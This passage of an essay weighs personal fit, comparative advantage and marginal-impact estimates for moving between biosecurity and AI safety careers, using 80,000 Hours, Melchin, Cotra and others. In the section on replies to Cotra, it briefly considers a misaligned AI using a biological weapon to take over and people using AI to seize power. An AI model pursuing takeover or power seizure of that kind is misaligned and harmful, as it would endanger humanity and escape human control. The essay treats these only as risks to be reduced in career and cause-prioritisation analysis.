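Waiting also does more harm if powerful AI is close. Cold Takes gave a better than 10% chance that AI able to automate scientific research would arrive within about 15 years. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Someone who agrees with Clark has little time to build skills elsewhere, but also little time to retrain. If the virologist needed two years to become useful in AI safety, she might spend most of the period that mattered as a beginner. A short deadline favours whatever a person can already do well, and for some people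 that is an AI job.

### When experts disagree about causes

Brewer describes a fit-first view, in which fit mostly decides among a shortlist of good causes. Brewer suggests that caring about a subject may be necessary to become one of the best in the world at it. In fields where performance varies widely, differences in how well someone performs can then easily outweigh a one- to tenfold difference in importance between causes.

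A tenfold limit would cover many of the plausible gaps between AI safety and pandemic prevention. But the person also needs an *R* of up to 10, and loving one subject gives them that only if they would be far worse at the other. If a virologist came to care about AI after six months of reading, she might lose much of her supposed advantage.

Brewer also notes that many capable people with similar values have thought for years about which causes matter most and still disagree. Brewer infers that nobody should be very confident in their own ranking and that the causes probably don't differ wildly in cost-effectiveness.

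The conclusion about confidence is stronger than the one about cost-effectiveness. One expert might think AI safety is ten times as valuable as pandemic prevention, while another thinks the reverse. If an average worker produces 1 unit of value in the weaker cause and 10 in the stronger, someone who trusts both experts equally should expect 5.5 units from an average worker in either field. The expected values are equal, so fit should decide, even though one cause may be ten times better. Finding out which expert was right would also be very valuable. Brewer accepts that disagreement alone isn't enough reason to suspend judgement, and someone who finds one expert's arguments much more convincing shouldn't weight the two equally.

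Brewer also favours personal fit because the future is hard to predict, while people are probably right about what they like, what they dislike and what especially suits them. 80,000 Hours is much less optimistic about self-knowledge. It advises people to test their fit because intuition works badly when results take years to arrive and there are few chances to practise, as in choosing a career. Brewer's claim is more convincing about what people enjoy than about what they would be good at. The virologist, for example, has direct evidence of how well she does in biosecurity, but very little of how well she would do in AI safety.

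### Why rank causes at all?

80,000 Hours treats ranking causes and judging fit as separate steps, so ranking is still useful even if the final decision depends on fit. In *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*, 80,000 Hours asks readers to list 5–15 problems in rough order of priority without considering their own fit. Readers then think of specific roles and judge their fit for those. The order matters because a field that looks unsuitable as a whole may contain a job that suits the reader well.

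80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* also advises starting with a broad list of high-impact options and then choosing by fit. Its more than 20 paths include technical AI safety research and work on nuclear weapons. It marks pandemic prevention as a key bottleneck, so the virologist's current field is already on the list.

Ranking is useful here because it rules out causes that no plausible advantage in fit could make the better choice. On Todd's estimate, AI safety is 10,000 times as valuable as a typical American social programme, while under the old scoring system fit could make a difference of at most 100 times. Even with the largest possible advantage in fit, the social programme would be the better choice only if the estimate were too high by a factor of more than 100.

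Choosing purely by fit within the shortlist can still reduce how much good someone does, because it ignores whatever differences remain. With a *G* of 5, the virologist would do half a unit less good by following that rule, but with a *G* of 20 she would do 2 units instead of 10.

Letting fit decide is safe only if the shortlisted causes are similar in value, or if nobody can tell which is most valuable. Otherwise, the person choosing should weigh fit against the difference in value. 80,000 Hours says that a less pressing area can be the better choice for someone with an unusually good opportunity or fit. It also says that the people it advises are often tempted by a second-tier problem because it seems easier to enter. If the top problem might offer ten times the impact, 80,000 Hours thinks they should often spend some time testing their fit for it first.

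### Fit and liking what one already does

In *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, Joris writes that many people who treat their enthusiasm for a problem such as climate change as proof of fit overestimate their fit or underestimate how much options differ in impact. Others, in Joris's view, want to help with one particular problem but believe they want to do the most good.

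In the comments, Mjreard suggested that fit lends itself to this kind of reasoning because it is imprecise and each person can claim to know their own abilities best. That makes it easy to assume a high fit for the option they already prefer. 80,000 Hours also warned, alongside its scoring system, that people are biased towards continuing with what they have done before and underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a new problem.

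Another commenter, Amber Dawn, argued that motivation and existing ties to an issue are a big part of fit, especially when many jobs in the movement have far too many applicants. Someone who took up AI safety without feeling excited about it would have to compete with people who already had expertise and found it easier to work hard. 80,000 Hours suggests trying to become interested in a pressing problem first, and working on something else if that fails.

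The virologist's interest in viruses suggests that she will keep working hard, but she needs other evidence that her work is good. Her success may also depend partly on her colleagues. The career guide cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm hired them. If her group helps her do well, she would lose that help by moving, whether to AI safety or to another biosecurity laboratory.

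The same caution applies to people who study the inner workings of AI systems because they already liked doing so. Their enjoyment is no better evidence of impact than the virologist's, but Lorenzo Buonanno, also commenting on the essay, observed that they don't often hear Joris's advice.

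## The case for dividing work by comparative advantage

The virologist can compare her fit ratio with the cause gap without knowing who else is looking for a job. But if a programmer who would be of little use in biosecurity wants the same AI safety post, the virologist might do more good by leaving it to him, even if her own comparison slightly favours taking it. Dividing work by comparative advantage can even put a person in the job they fit worse.

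### Two people and two jobs

Todd set out the argument in a 2018 article for 80,000 Hours. In his example, Carlie and Dave are each choosing between research and outreach, and would do these amounts of good:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have unlimited places, both people should do outreach. Together they then do 11 units of good, more than under any other arrangement. Each person is in the job where they individually do the most good, so comparative advantage doesn't affect the choice.

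Now suppose a second person in either job would add nothing. If Dave does outreach and Carlie does research, they produce 4 + 2 = 6 units of good. If they swap, they produce 1 + 7 = 8. Dave should therefore do research, although he is worse at research than at outreach and worse at it than Carlie. He produces 3 fewer units in research than in outreach, while Carlie would produce 5 fewer.

Dave's personal fit is better for outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, than for research, where he is 50% as productive. An adviser who looked at his fit and ignored the shortage of places would send him to the wrong job.

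Who should do which job depends on how the results of the two jobs combine. Todd's example compares differences in productivity because the good done in the two jobs adds up. Economics textbooks usually compare ratios, which would move Dave from research to outreach, since he is 4 times as productive in outreach as in research and Carlie is 3.5 times as productive. Dave would also belong in outreach if the two contributions multiplied because outreach was worth more when there was more research to publicise (2 × 4 = 8, against 7 × 1 = 7). Todd works through a multiplying version in an appendix, but there he gives Dave 3 for outreach instead of 4, so the total is higher with Dave in research (7, against 6).

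The virologist's case works the same way. She would do 2 units of good in biosecurity and 2.5 in AI safety. Suppose there is one post in each field, and one other person will take whichever she doesn't. That person might be the programmer, who would do 0.5 units in biosecurity and 5 in AI safety, or a more experienced virologist, who would do 4 in biosecurity and 2.5 in AI safety.

| Other candidate | Total if she works in biosecurity | Total if she works in AI safety |
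|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 |
| More experienced virologist | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 |

Her abilities are the same in both rows. If the other candidate is the programmer, she should stay in biosecurity, even though AI safety is her single-player advantage. If the other candidate is the more experienced virologist, she should leave, even though her fit is 2 for biosecurity and only 0.5 for AI safety.

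### When other people change the answer

These results depend on the limit of one place in each field. If AI safety could take both the virologist and the programmer without either becoming less useful, they would do 7.5 units of good there in total, and the virologist should move to AI safety after all. Real fields seldom have a strict limit, but returns often fall as more people join. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a research group that needs one economist, one biologist and one psychologist, and gains less from a second of each.

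In a large field, the value of each additional worker may fall too slowly for comparative advantage to matter. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* pointed out that the hundredth operations worker is worth nearly as much as the ninety-ninth, because there is always more useful work to do. The argument is therefore much stronger for a particular job, such as head of the waste-water group, than for biosecurity as a whole.

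Comparative advantage can also matter without falling returns if the jobs are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. In another example from 80,000 Hours, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. A Carlie can do 3 units of good in direct work or earn $4 to give away, while a Dave can do 1 unit or earn $2. Every direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, they can pay for all 30 Carlies, who do 90 units of good. If 20 Carlies earn the money instead, they can pay for everyone else, but the direct workers do only 60 units. So the Daves should earn to give, even though the Carlies are better at earning.

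For some kinds of work, it is better to concentrate people than to divide them. In the appendix to the same article, Todd considers a case where the value of each job rises with the square of the talent put into it. Carlie and Dave then produce 100 units of value if both work in outreach and 50 if they split up. If AI safety researchers become much more productive by working together, dividing people between fields could do harm.

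People also have to respond to one another's choices. Suppose Dave will do outreach whatever Carlie does. She would then add nothing in outreach and 2 units in research, so she should do research, which reverses the earlier advice. This assumes that Dave can keep his place. An employer able to choose between them for outreach would pick Carlie, and her 7 units alone would exceed the 6 they would produce together with Dave in outreach and Carlie in research. Whether someone stays in a role therefore depends on employers as well as on that person.

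In a market, people adjust what they do in response to prices. If Britain has a comparative advantage over Portugal in cloth, British producers make more money by selling cloth and buying wine. Charitable work has no comparable price for impact, so according to 80,000 Hours, how well people adjust depends on whether they know what is in short supply, care enough to act on it, and agree about what is valuable. In 2018, the organisation thought the effective altruism community was at least somewhat responsive to shortages, though word about them could take time to spread.

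The effective altruism community's skills also matched its needs poorly. If 70% of a group are best suited to research and 30% to operations, but the work needs equal numbers, some of the people best suited to research should do operations. 80,000 Hours expected such cases because the community had an unusually large supply of philosophers and an unusual need for people interested in existential risk.

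Another commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* objected that people who share the same values don't need the idea, because each should do whatever adds most given what others are doing. That works if Carlie chooses first, since she takes outreach and Dave sees that only research is left. If Dave chooses first and considers only himself, he takes outreach, Carlie is left with research, and they do 6 units of good instead of 8. Looking at the value of one more worker is enough once everyone else has settled on a job, but people who are choosing at the same time can do better by talking to each other.

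### Trading places between causes

In that essay, published in April 2018, Denise Melchin extends the argument to people who disagree about which cause matters most. In her example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy but cares most about animal suffering. Bettina is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals and now thinks AI is vastly more important. Each could probably find acceptable work in the cause she prefers, but Melchin thinks they would achieve much more between them if Allison worked on AI and Bettina worked on factory farming.

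Suppose each woman would do 1 unit of work in the cause she prefers and 3 units in the other. Trading causes raises the work done in each from 1 unit to 3, so both women gain, however highly either of them values AI or animals.

Melchin also suggests that people who consider AI safety more important than biological risk should perhaps work on biological risk if they have suitable skills, because the community has too few people with those skills. Ajeya gave generalists similar advice in 2025, especially those who had a background in engineering or the physical sciences, or who wanted technical problems with clear feedback. She thought a biology degree was less necessary than people assumed. If she is right that one more generalist would now do more good in biosecurity, that person should move even if nobody moves the other way in exchange.

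One commenter on Melchin's essay was already doing what she proposed, working on biological risk because of comparative advantage, despite thinking AI was a bigger problem. The commenter was very probably Greg Lewis, a doctor who moved from public health medicine to research on biological catastrophes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The comment mentions earlier work in public health, and 80,000 Hours says comparative advantage was one of Lewis's reasons for entering the field, since few researchers in the community were doctors.

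Lewis expressed much the same view of the two risks in an interview, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought AI was probably the bigger risk and that biology should rank below it but above nuclear weapons, though he called this only a best guess. The head of biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, held similar views. In *Biosecurity at Open Phil*, a collection of forum comments, he calls AI substantially more important than biology for anyone concerned only with the long-term future.

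The 2018 commenter thought such moves were easier between causes of similar value. Many people concerned with the far future considered both AI and biology very important, with AI perhaps more important and biology perhaps more neglected. The commenter would still have told a flexible newcomer to look into AI first, but thought that temperament or comparative advantage could easily tip the decision towards biology. But someone who believed that work on the far future was hugely more valuable than work on animal welfare would probably keep doing it, even with a comparative advantage in animal welfare.

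This matters if we change Allison and Bettina's figures slightly, so that Bettina can do 4 units of work on AI instead of 1. If they trade, AI gets 3 units instead of 4, and farm animals get 3 instead of 1. Bettina should agree only if she thinks a unit of AI work is worth less than two units of work for animals. She thinks AI is vastly more important, so she should refuse. If a trade increases the work done on both causes, people should accept it however much more they value one of them, but this no longer holds when the trade reduces work on the cause they prefer.

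### Motivation and broken promises

People may lack the motivation to work well on a cause they consider second best. Melchin replies that many members of the community have already changed causes at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible. She herself became more interested in factory farming after hearing an interview about it. She also suspects that lack of motivation is seldom people's real reason for refusing to work on such a cause, since otherwise they would talk more about how to increase their motivation.

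The commenter who worked on biological risk was less optimistic because they had struggled with motivation in public health, even though they valued the work for its own sake. People might become keener on a cause by persuading themselves that it mattered more, but the commenter worried that this habit would damage people's judgement about other things. Learning to enjoy a type of work, such as operations, is less likely to do so.

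Another commenter on Melchin's essay thought the problem mostly affected researchers, whose job may include defending and refining their beliefs about a cause. Software developers and operations staff, the commenter argued, could do excellent work without a strong opinion on which cause was best. In reply, the commenter from biological risk quoted a colleague in operations, Tanya Singh, who said that sharing her organisation's values had made her happier and changed how she approached her work. Neither side offered evidence beyond personal experience. The problem is less of a concern for the virologist than for Allison or Bettina, since she believes that preventing pandemics is extremely valuable even if AI safety is more so.

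Explicit trades are also hard to enforce. If one person becomes vegetarian in return for another's donations to a poverty charity, either can stop when the other does, but a career is much harder to reverse. One commenter imagined a pair in which one person gains operations experience, which is useful almost anywhere, while the other gains specialist knowledge of a cause they don't prioritise. If the first person withdraws, the second can't easily move to other work. The commenter concluded that people should look for partners who have suitable skills and would find it about as hard to withdraw as they would.

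Melchin accepts that most direct swaps are probably impractical. She suggests a donor could instead give money to the cause someone leaves. A commenter asked what would happen if the donor promised monthly payments and then ran out of money, or paid everything at once and the worker lost interest. Melchin also proposes a social norm of admiring people who work outside their favourite cause. She thinks the community may be stuck because nobody wants to cooperate while expecting others not to, and that people who already cooperate could help by saying so publicly.

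One critic in the comments argued that a norm of this kind may make the community drift towards whatever is already popular, because people who join a cause without a definite promise in return still draw attention to it and make it seem more valuable. The critic would accept only explicit trades on good terms, but Melchin considers those impractical.

These problems are smaller when people share an aim. The virologist and the programmer both want to reduce existential risk, so each benefits from whatever the other achieves. Neither has to return a favour, and they have no reason to break the agreement unless their estimates change.

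### Compared with whom?

A person's comparative advantage can also change when someone else joins the movement. A commenter on Melchin's essay described C, who is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so C takes an operations job and D does research. Later the movement grows, and E, who is better at operations than C, joins. By then C would find it hard to return to research, where C had the larger advantage over D.

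Another commenter noted that C's years in operations weren't wasted, because C did the work before E arrived. Whether C made a mistake depends on how long it took E to arrive and how much the early work mattered. A third commenter recalled that the community had been short of web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff, and suggested that people with broad skills should fill whatever gap there was at the time. That is good advice for generalists, but a specialist such as a virologist would find it harder to follow.

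One commenter expected biologists to become relatively plentiful as effective altruism grew, because its members' skills would become more like those of graduates in general. Universities had roughly as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, but the commenter thought the community would want five to ten times as many people working on AI as on biological risk. This was a weak reason for someone equally suited to both to choose AI, and the commenter thought it mattered less if work done now was much more valuable than work done in five or ten years.

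80,000 Hours agreed that the community would probably come to resemble the wider population but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It listed knowledge of biological risk among the skills that are rare in the general population and therefore worth learning. Both predictions could be right if many people study biology but few study how a pandemic could threaten civilisation.

Whether the virologist is unusual also depends on the comparison group. Lewis's medical training was rare among effective altruist researchers, but he told Lempel and colleagues that at expert meetings he had about average credentials and below-average experience. Some people there had worked on public health preparedness for longer than he had been alive. He could bring a concern for the long-term future, which many of them might not.

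Melchin usually recommends that people compare themselves with others in effective altruism, but makes an exception for jobs that outsiders can fill. Her example is development economists at the United Nations, of whom the world already has a decent number. If an ordinary public health scientist would run the waste-water group just as well, the virologist shouldn't conclude that she is needed there just because few of her friends know about viruses. If the group needs someone who cares about unfamiliar, engineered diseases as well as seasonal flu, comparing herself with others in effective altruism is more informative.

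### A popular idea that people often misapply

People can accept this reasoning and still misapply it. The 2022 forum post *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* describes conversations with prospective employees of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some said they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, so they should stay there and leave jobs at the centre to others. They had considered how rare their skill was but not how much it was needed. A 40th-percentile graphic designer at an effective altruist organisation may sometimes be more useful to the world than an almost unrivalled expert on that database.

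The virologist could make the same mistake by treating her rank among virologists as a reason to stay. The post recommends applying for the job and letting the employer compare candidates, because applicants rarely know who else is available. It accepts reasoning like Carlie and Dave's when two friends are the only candidates for two jobs with one opening each, but describes this as rare. It concludes that the theory misleads people more often than it helps.

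*Counterintuitive Comparative Advantage* (Dai, 2018) describes the opposite error. As a student, Wei Dai thought he was a natural programmer and would have laughed at the idea of a career in philosophy. He later decided he was a terrible philosopher, but that nearly everyone else was even worse and some of the questions might be very important. He thought being among the first to notice a problem could be an even larger source of comparative advantage, because everyone else is bad at solving a problem they don't know exists.

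Ben Pace commented that when his friends justified career choices by comparative advantage, he tended not to think their plans were good. Dai replied that he was making a similar point, that the idea is trickier to use than people think. Like those in the 2022 post, these are impressions and don't show how often such plans fail. They suggest that people should have evidence about other candidates before using comparative advantage to overrule a choice based on value and fit.

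### What one person can find out

80,000 Hours recommends starting with single-player advantage and adjusting it as far as the evidence allows. To judge her fit for a field, the virologist needs to know how she compares with others in it. To work out her comparative advantage exactly, she would also need to know how well all of them would do in every other job open to them.

The calculation is manageable when two people know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and another person, Matt, each considered either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They thought Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, although, leaving Matt's plans aside, he might have had more impact by earning. The calculation is harder with a third person. If the virologist takes the first job, the programmer may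 take the second, but if the virologist takes the second, a stranger may take the first.

80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer how much the applicant would achieve in the role and how much the next-best candidate would. One way to get a number is to ask what yearly donation the organisation would value as highly as the applicant's work. The answers are very rough, and comparing two organisations also requires a judgement about how much good each does with a dollar.

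She should then ask what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. Suppose the AI safety employer thinks she would do 2.5 units of good and the runner-up would do 2. If she stays in biosecurity, she and the runner-up do 4 units in total. If she takes the AI safety job and nobody fills her old one, they do 2.5 units plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. She should take it only if the runner-up would do more than 1.5 units in another job. A strong runner-up is therefore a much weaker reason to decline if they have good alternatives.

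Friends are a poor guide to which skills are scarce, because people tend to spend time with others like themselves. A virologist whose friends are all biologists may think her skills are common, even if they are scarce among people working on existential risk. 80,000 Hours recommends surveys of the skills organisations need and the skills people have, and suggests asking which shortages will last. Applications also provide evidence. One commenter on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* considered himself a better software engineer than writer, but had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism and kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. He began to wonder whether to combine the two skills by explaining AI safety research to other people.

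## How much more an extra person achieves in AI safety

Most of the virologist's calculations so far assume a *G* of 5, but plausible estimates range from below 1, which would make pandemic prevention the better cause for an average worker, to above 10. Much of this range comes from different estimates of how many people already work on each problem and how much of each risk they could remove.

### From the size of a risk to the value of one worker

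With the risks at 25% from AI and 2% from pandemics, as before, AI is 12.5 times as dangerous. To calculate *G* from that ratio, the virologist needs to know what share of each risk one more worker could remove, which depends on how much others are already doing about it.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort removes about the same amount of risk. Growing a field from 100 people to 200 would do as much good as growing it from 1,000 to 2,000, so each newcomer to the smaller field would do ten times as much. On this assumption,

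marginal impact ≈ (risk × fraction removed by doubling effort) ÷ current effort

The bracketed term is the good done by doubling the field, and dividing it by current effort gives the average good done per newcomer. Because returns diminish, the first newcomer does about 1.4 times as much good as the average one, but this is true in both fields, so it doesn't affect *G*.

Here is the calculation with made-up figures for effort and solvability:

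| Assumption added | Effect | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 25% from AI and 2% from pandemics | 25 ÷ 2 | 12.5 |
| AI safety has five times as much effort, and the problems are equally solvable | ÷ 5 | 2.5 |
| Doubling pandemic work removes twice as large a fraction of its risk | ÷ 2 | 1.25 |

On these assumptions, an average worker does 1.25 times as much good in AI safety, not the 12.5 times implied by the first row alone. Allowing for the chance that AI destroys humanity anyway multiplies *G* by about 1.3 (0.98 ÷ 0.75), which raises the 1.25 to 1.6.

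Logarithmic returns are a convenient guess. If a field needs a minimum number of people before it achieves much, the formula overstates the advantage of joining a small one.

### Counting people and money

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, 600 of them technical. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* gives an estimate of about 160 people working full-time on existential risks from biology. AI safety would then have almost seven times as many people, and if the two fields were equally solvable, *G* would be about 1.8.

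Both numbers are rough. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) draws on several weeks spent mapping AI safety organisations for MATS, which trains researchers in the field. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a simple headcount could include him four times, while the contractor who did the mapping would not be counted. AI companies may add fewer people to the count than their size suggests. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

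The earlier warning about comparing broad causes with narrow ones also applies here. Comparing Todd's loose upper limit of 10,000 people working on AI risks with 160 biosecurity specialists would reduce *G* to 0.2.

Counting money can produce the opposite error. Todd estimates that philanthropists spend $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, and that all spending on preventing the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an older 80,000 Hours profile, estimated that the billions spent each year on biosecurity were worth about $1 billion after adjusting for quality. If AI safety also received the equivalent of $1 billion, the two fields would receive equal effort and *G* would go back up to 12.5.

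A better count of the people working on a problem includes whoever would otherwise do the newcomer's work. If health agencies would pay for a virologist's waste-water sequencing anyway, her job is less neglected than a count of 160 people suggests. But if those agencies care mainly about seasonal flu, most of their budget won't affect whether anyone detects an engineered virus.

These figures could also change quickly. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next $40 billion a year for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depended on two share listings. Anthropic has since gone public. If new money doubled the number of people in AI safety while biosecurity stayed the same size, *G* would fall from 1.8 to 0.9.

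The biosecurity field is so small that one new institution could have a similar effect in the other direction. According to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. If the laboratory brought 100 more people into work on existential risks from biology, *G* would rise from 1.8 to about 3.

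*Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* lists three young US biosecurity companies that have raised $49 million between them, but the federal government's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs.

A field may need people just as much after it gets more money. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* describes biosecurity as having a clear plan and available funding but too few entrepreneurial people to carry out big projects. If so, a new grant would make the next good manager more valuable, because there would be another project to run.

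### How much of each risk could people remove?

The figures for solvability are much weaker than the headcounts. Hazem assumes that doubling all research on AI safety would remove 5% of the risk, after finding a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that suggested 5–10%. He says he had to make the number up because nobody has measured it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses an average of 3%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, a wider gap than in most disputes about how dangerous AI is.

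Estimates for biosecurity tend to be more optimistic. Snyder-Beattie and Alley (2022), in *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)*, thought most of the projects on their list could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current size. How much each extra person achieves depends on how many people a project needs. If the field has 160 people and returns are logarithmic, a project that needs 16 people to remove 1% of the risk implies that doubling the field would remove about 7%. If the project needs only five people, doubling the field would remove about 23%.

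Compared with 5% for AI safety, these figures make pandemic prevention about 1.5 to 4.5 times as solvable. Using the specialist headcounts, *G* would then be between 0.4 and 1.2. But other people may have taken some of the easiest pandemic prevention projects since 2022, which would raise *G*.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* reports an even more hopeful estimate, that protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early detection and medical treatments could remove almost 95% of the risk. This assumes that people have already built and distributed these defences. If doing so took six doublings of the field, to around 10,000 people, each doubling would remove about 16% of today's risk, which would still be three times the figure for AI safety.

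Most of these optimistic estimates come from people who work on biosecurity or want others to join them. They may have seen good opportunities that outsiders miss, or they may underestimate how hard it is to get governments to buy millions of respirators.

### Ajeya Cotra's advice to switch

Ajeya Cotra's October 2025 forum post is a reason to think the gap is small. She put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still advised some generalists to move to biosecurity because it was more neglected and had clearer tasks. By generalists she meant people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done.

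She thought it was much harder in AI, especially outside technical safety, to find straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem. She suggested applying to work with her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose team was helping to start and expand biosecurity organisations.

Cotra thought the move would particularly suit people frustrated by how hard it is to tell whether work on AI is useful, or even does more good than harm, and technically minded people who weren't suited to machine learning research. She added that biosecurity was not her field, that she hadn't thought very deeply about the question, and that she was partly relying on others to judge the size of the biological risk.

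Her estimates fit her advice if biosecurity is sufficiently neglected and solvable. At the midpoints of her ranges, AI is 12.5 times as dangerous as biology. If AI safety has almost seven times as many people, an average generalist does more good in biosecurity when pandemic prevention is at least 1.8 times as solvable as AI safety. At 20% for AI and 3% for biology, *G* is slightly below 1 even if the two problems are equally solvable. At 30% and 1%, pandemic prevention would have to be more than four times as solvable for *G* to fall below 1.

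None of this shows that personal fit can outweigh a large gap. Generalists probably have an *R* close to 1, so they should move only if *G* is below 1 for people like them. A specialist who thinks *G* is 10 can't use Cotra's post as a reason to stay in biosecurity, because Cotra argues that the marginal gap is small or even reversed.

*G* may also differ between kinds of worker. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* proposes that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people should choose biology, partly because AI has a greater shortage of specific skills such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy. *G* could therefore be well above 1 for an excellent machine learning researcher but below 1 for an operations manager. This makes a low *G* more plausible for the virologist if she is thinking of running operations at an AI safety organisation.

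### The replies to Cotra

The forecaster Eli Lifland asked Cotra whether her estimate for biology included catastrophes that AI helped cause. She guessed that it included people using AI to invent and release worse weapons, but not a misaligned AI using a biological weapon to take over. Better defences against disease could also help against such a takeover, so her comparison was somewhat unfair to biosecurity. She didn't think the effect was huge, because biological weapons are only one way an AI might take over.

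However, even a small share of AI risk is large compared with 2%. Suppose a tenth of the 25% risk from AI involves engineered disease. People working on biological defences would then be reducing a risk of 4.5%, and the risk that AI safety workers reduce would be 5.6 times as large instead of 12.5 times. Biological defences would reduce AI risk by less than this if an AI that couldn't use a virus would find another method.

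Lifland mainly objected that comparing chances of catastrophe leaves out much of what AI safety could achieve. This work might make the future better by shaping how humanity uses AI, reduce the risk of vast future suffering, or stop someone from using AI to seize power. He also saw a general case for working on whichever development will do most to determine the future, particularly if it may arrive soon.

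Cotra agreed that anyone who cared about these things and was well suited to working on them had a much stronger reason than most to choose AI. But she said that the vast majority of generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and more ordinary misuse, work that seemed to her fairly comparable with biosecurity. She also said that Snyder-Beattie expected superintelligence about as soon as she did, and that the estimates already allowed for this.

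Both can be right, because jobs in AI safety vary widely. If shaping AI's benefits doubled the value of an average job, *G* would rise from 1.8 to 3.6, but it would stay at 1.8 for someone who works only on preventing takeover.

AI-enabled power grabs illustrate why the choice of job matters. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how likely they are, but thinks the problem is so neglected that working on it might be even more important than working on AI takeover. Todd says only tens of people focus on it directly. If 50 people were working on it and the risk were 2%, the same as from pandemics, an average newcomer there would do 3.2 times as much good as one in biosecurity, assuming the two problems are equally solvable. The difference would come from the field having less than a third as many people.

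The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that biology posed much existential risk. In his reply to Cotra, he wrote that there was little evidence for it, that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about, and that the answers he did get weren't very plausible. Snyder-Beattie responded with the example of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. He would consider it an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and few natural predators might be able to eat them.

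Mirror life is a specific scenario of the kind critics complain nobody will name, but it doesn't justify any particular probability. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly notes that warnings about AI-assisted attacks rest on limited evidence because no such attack has happened. If Thorstad's doubts led someone to put the risk from biology at 0.2% instead of 2%, *G* would rise from 1.8 to 18.

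Anyone who lowers the estimate of biological risk for lack of evidence should hold the AI estimate to the same standard. Hazem's collected estimates include one from a forecasting tournament, where superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. Using that figure alongside Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% for biology would make pandemics the larger risk, but only because the two numbers come from people with very different ideas about what counts as evidence. Hazem suggests using the same model for both risks so that people have to be consistent.

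*G* is easy to get wrong. In his own post, he attributed a 0.75% estimate of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and one of its members replied that the group had published 25%. That mistake alone would change *G* by a factor of 33.

### Other published comparisons

Denkenberger and colleagues compare AI safety with resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. In their two models, the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods is 4 and 6 times as cost-effective as money for AI safety, equivalent to a *G* of about 0.25 and 0.17. The next dollar spent on them at the time was 100 and 400 times as cost-effective, or a *G* of 0.01 and 0.0025. These ratios are per dollar, so they apply to workers only if people cost about the same in both fields.

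The result is mainly due to how neglected resilient foods are. People had spent under $1 million directly on resilient foods for catastrophes, and with logarithmic returns the first few million dollars are extremely valuable. The result is little evidence about nuclear policy in general. Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on preventing nuclear war at billions of dollars a year, so someone joining an arms control organisation could face a much higher *G* than someone working on resilient foods.

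The inputs for AI are also out of date. In the models, existential risk from AI is only about 5%, and around 500 people are working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Raising the risk to 25% makes AI safety almost five times as valuable, but raising the headcount to 1,100 cuts its value by more than half. With both changes, the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would be about two or three times as cost-effective as money for AI safety. All four authors had connections to resilient foods research, and one of the two models relied on a survey that only eight of 32 researchers answered, including two who co-wrote the paper.

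More recent comparisons mostly lack numbers. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey writes that Coefficient Giving's team for training and recruiting people thinks biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety on the margin. That suggests a *G* below 1, at least for people who run courses and research programmes. This depends on biosecurity having few such programmes and on AI making dangerous pathogens easier to engineer.

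*AIxBio looks pretty bad* also implies a *G* below 1, though perhaps only slightly. It recommends that the next three to five suitable people go into biology and doesn't say what the tenth should do. Five more people would expand a field of 160 by only 3%, too little to noticeably change an average worker's impact. A limit of three to five makes more sense if a few particular projects need leaders.

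These opinions aren't independent. Cotra took her biological estimate largely from Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity team at the organisation where she and Abbey also worked. Three recommendations to move people into biosecurity may therefore depend heavily on one person's view of the risk. The claim that the field is short of people is better supported, because it comes partly from people trying to hire.

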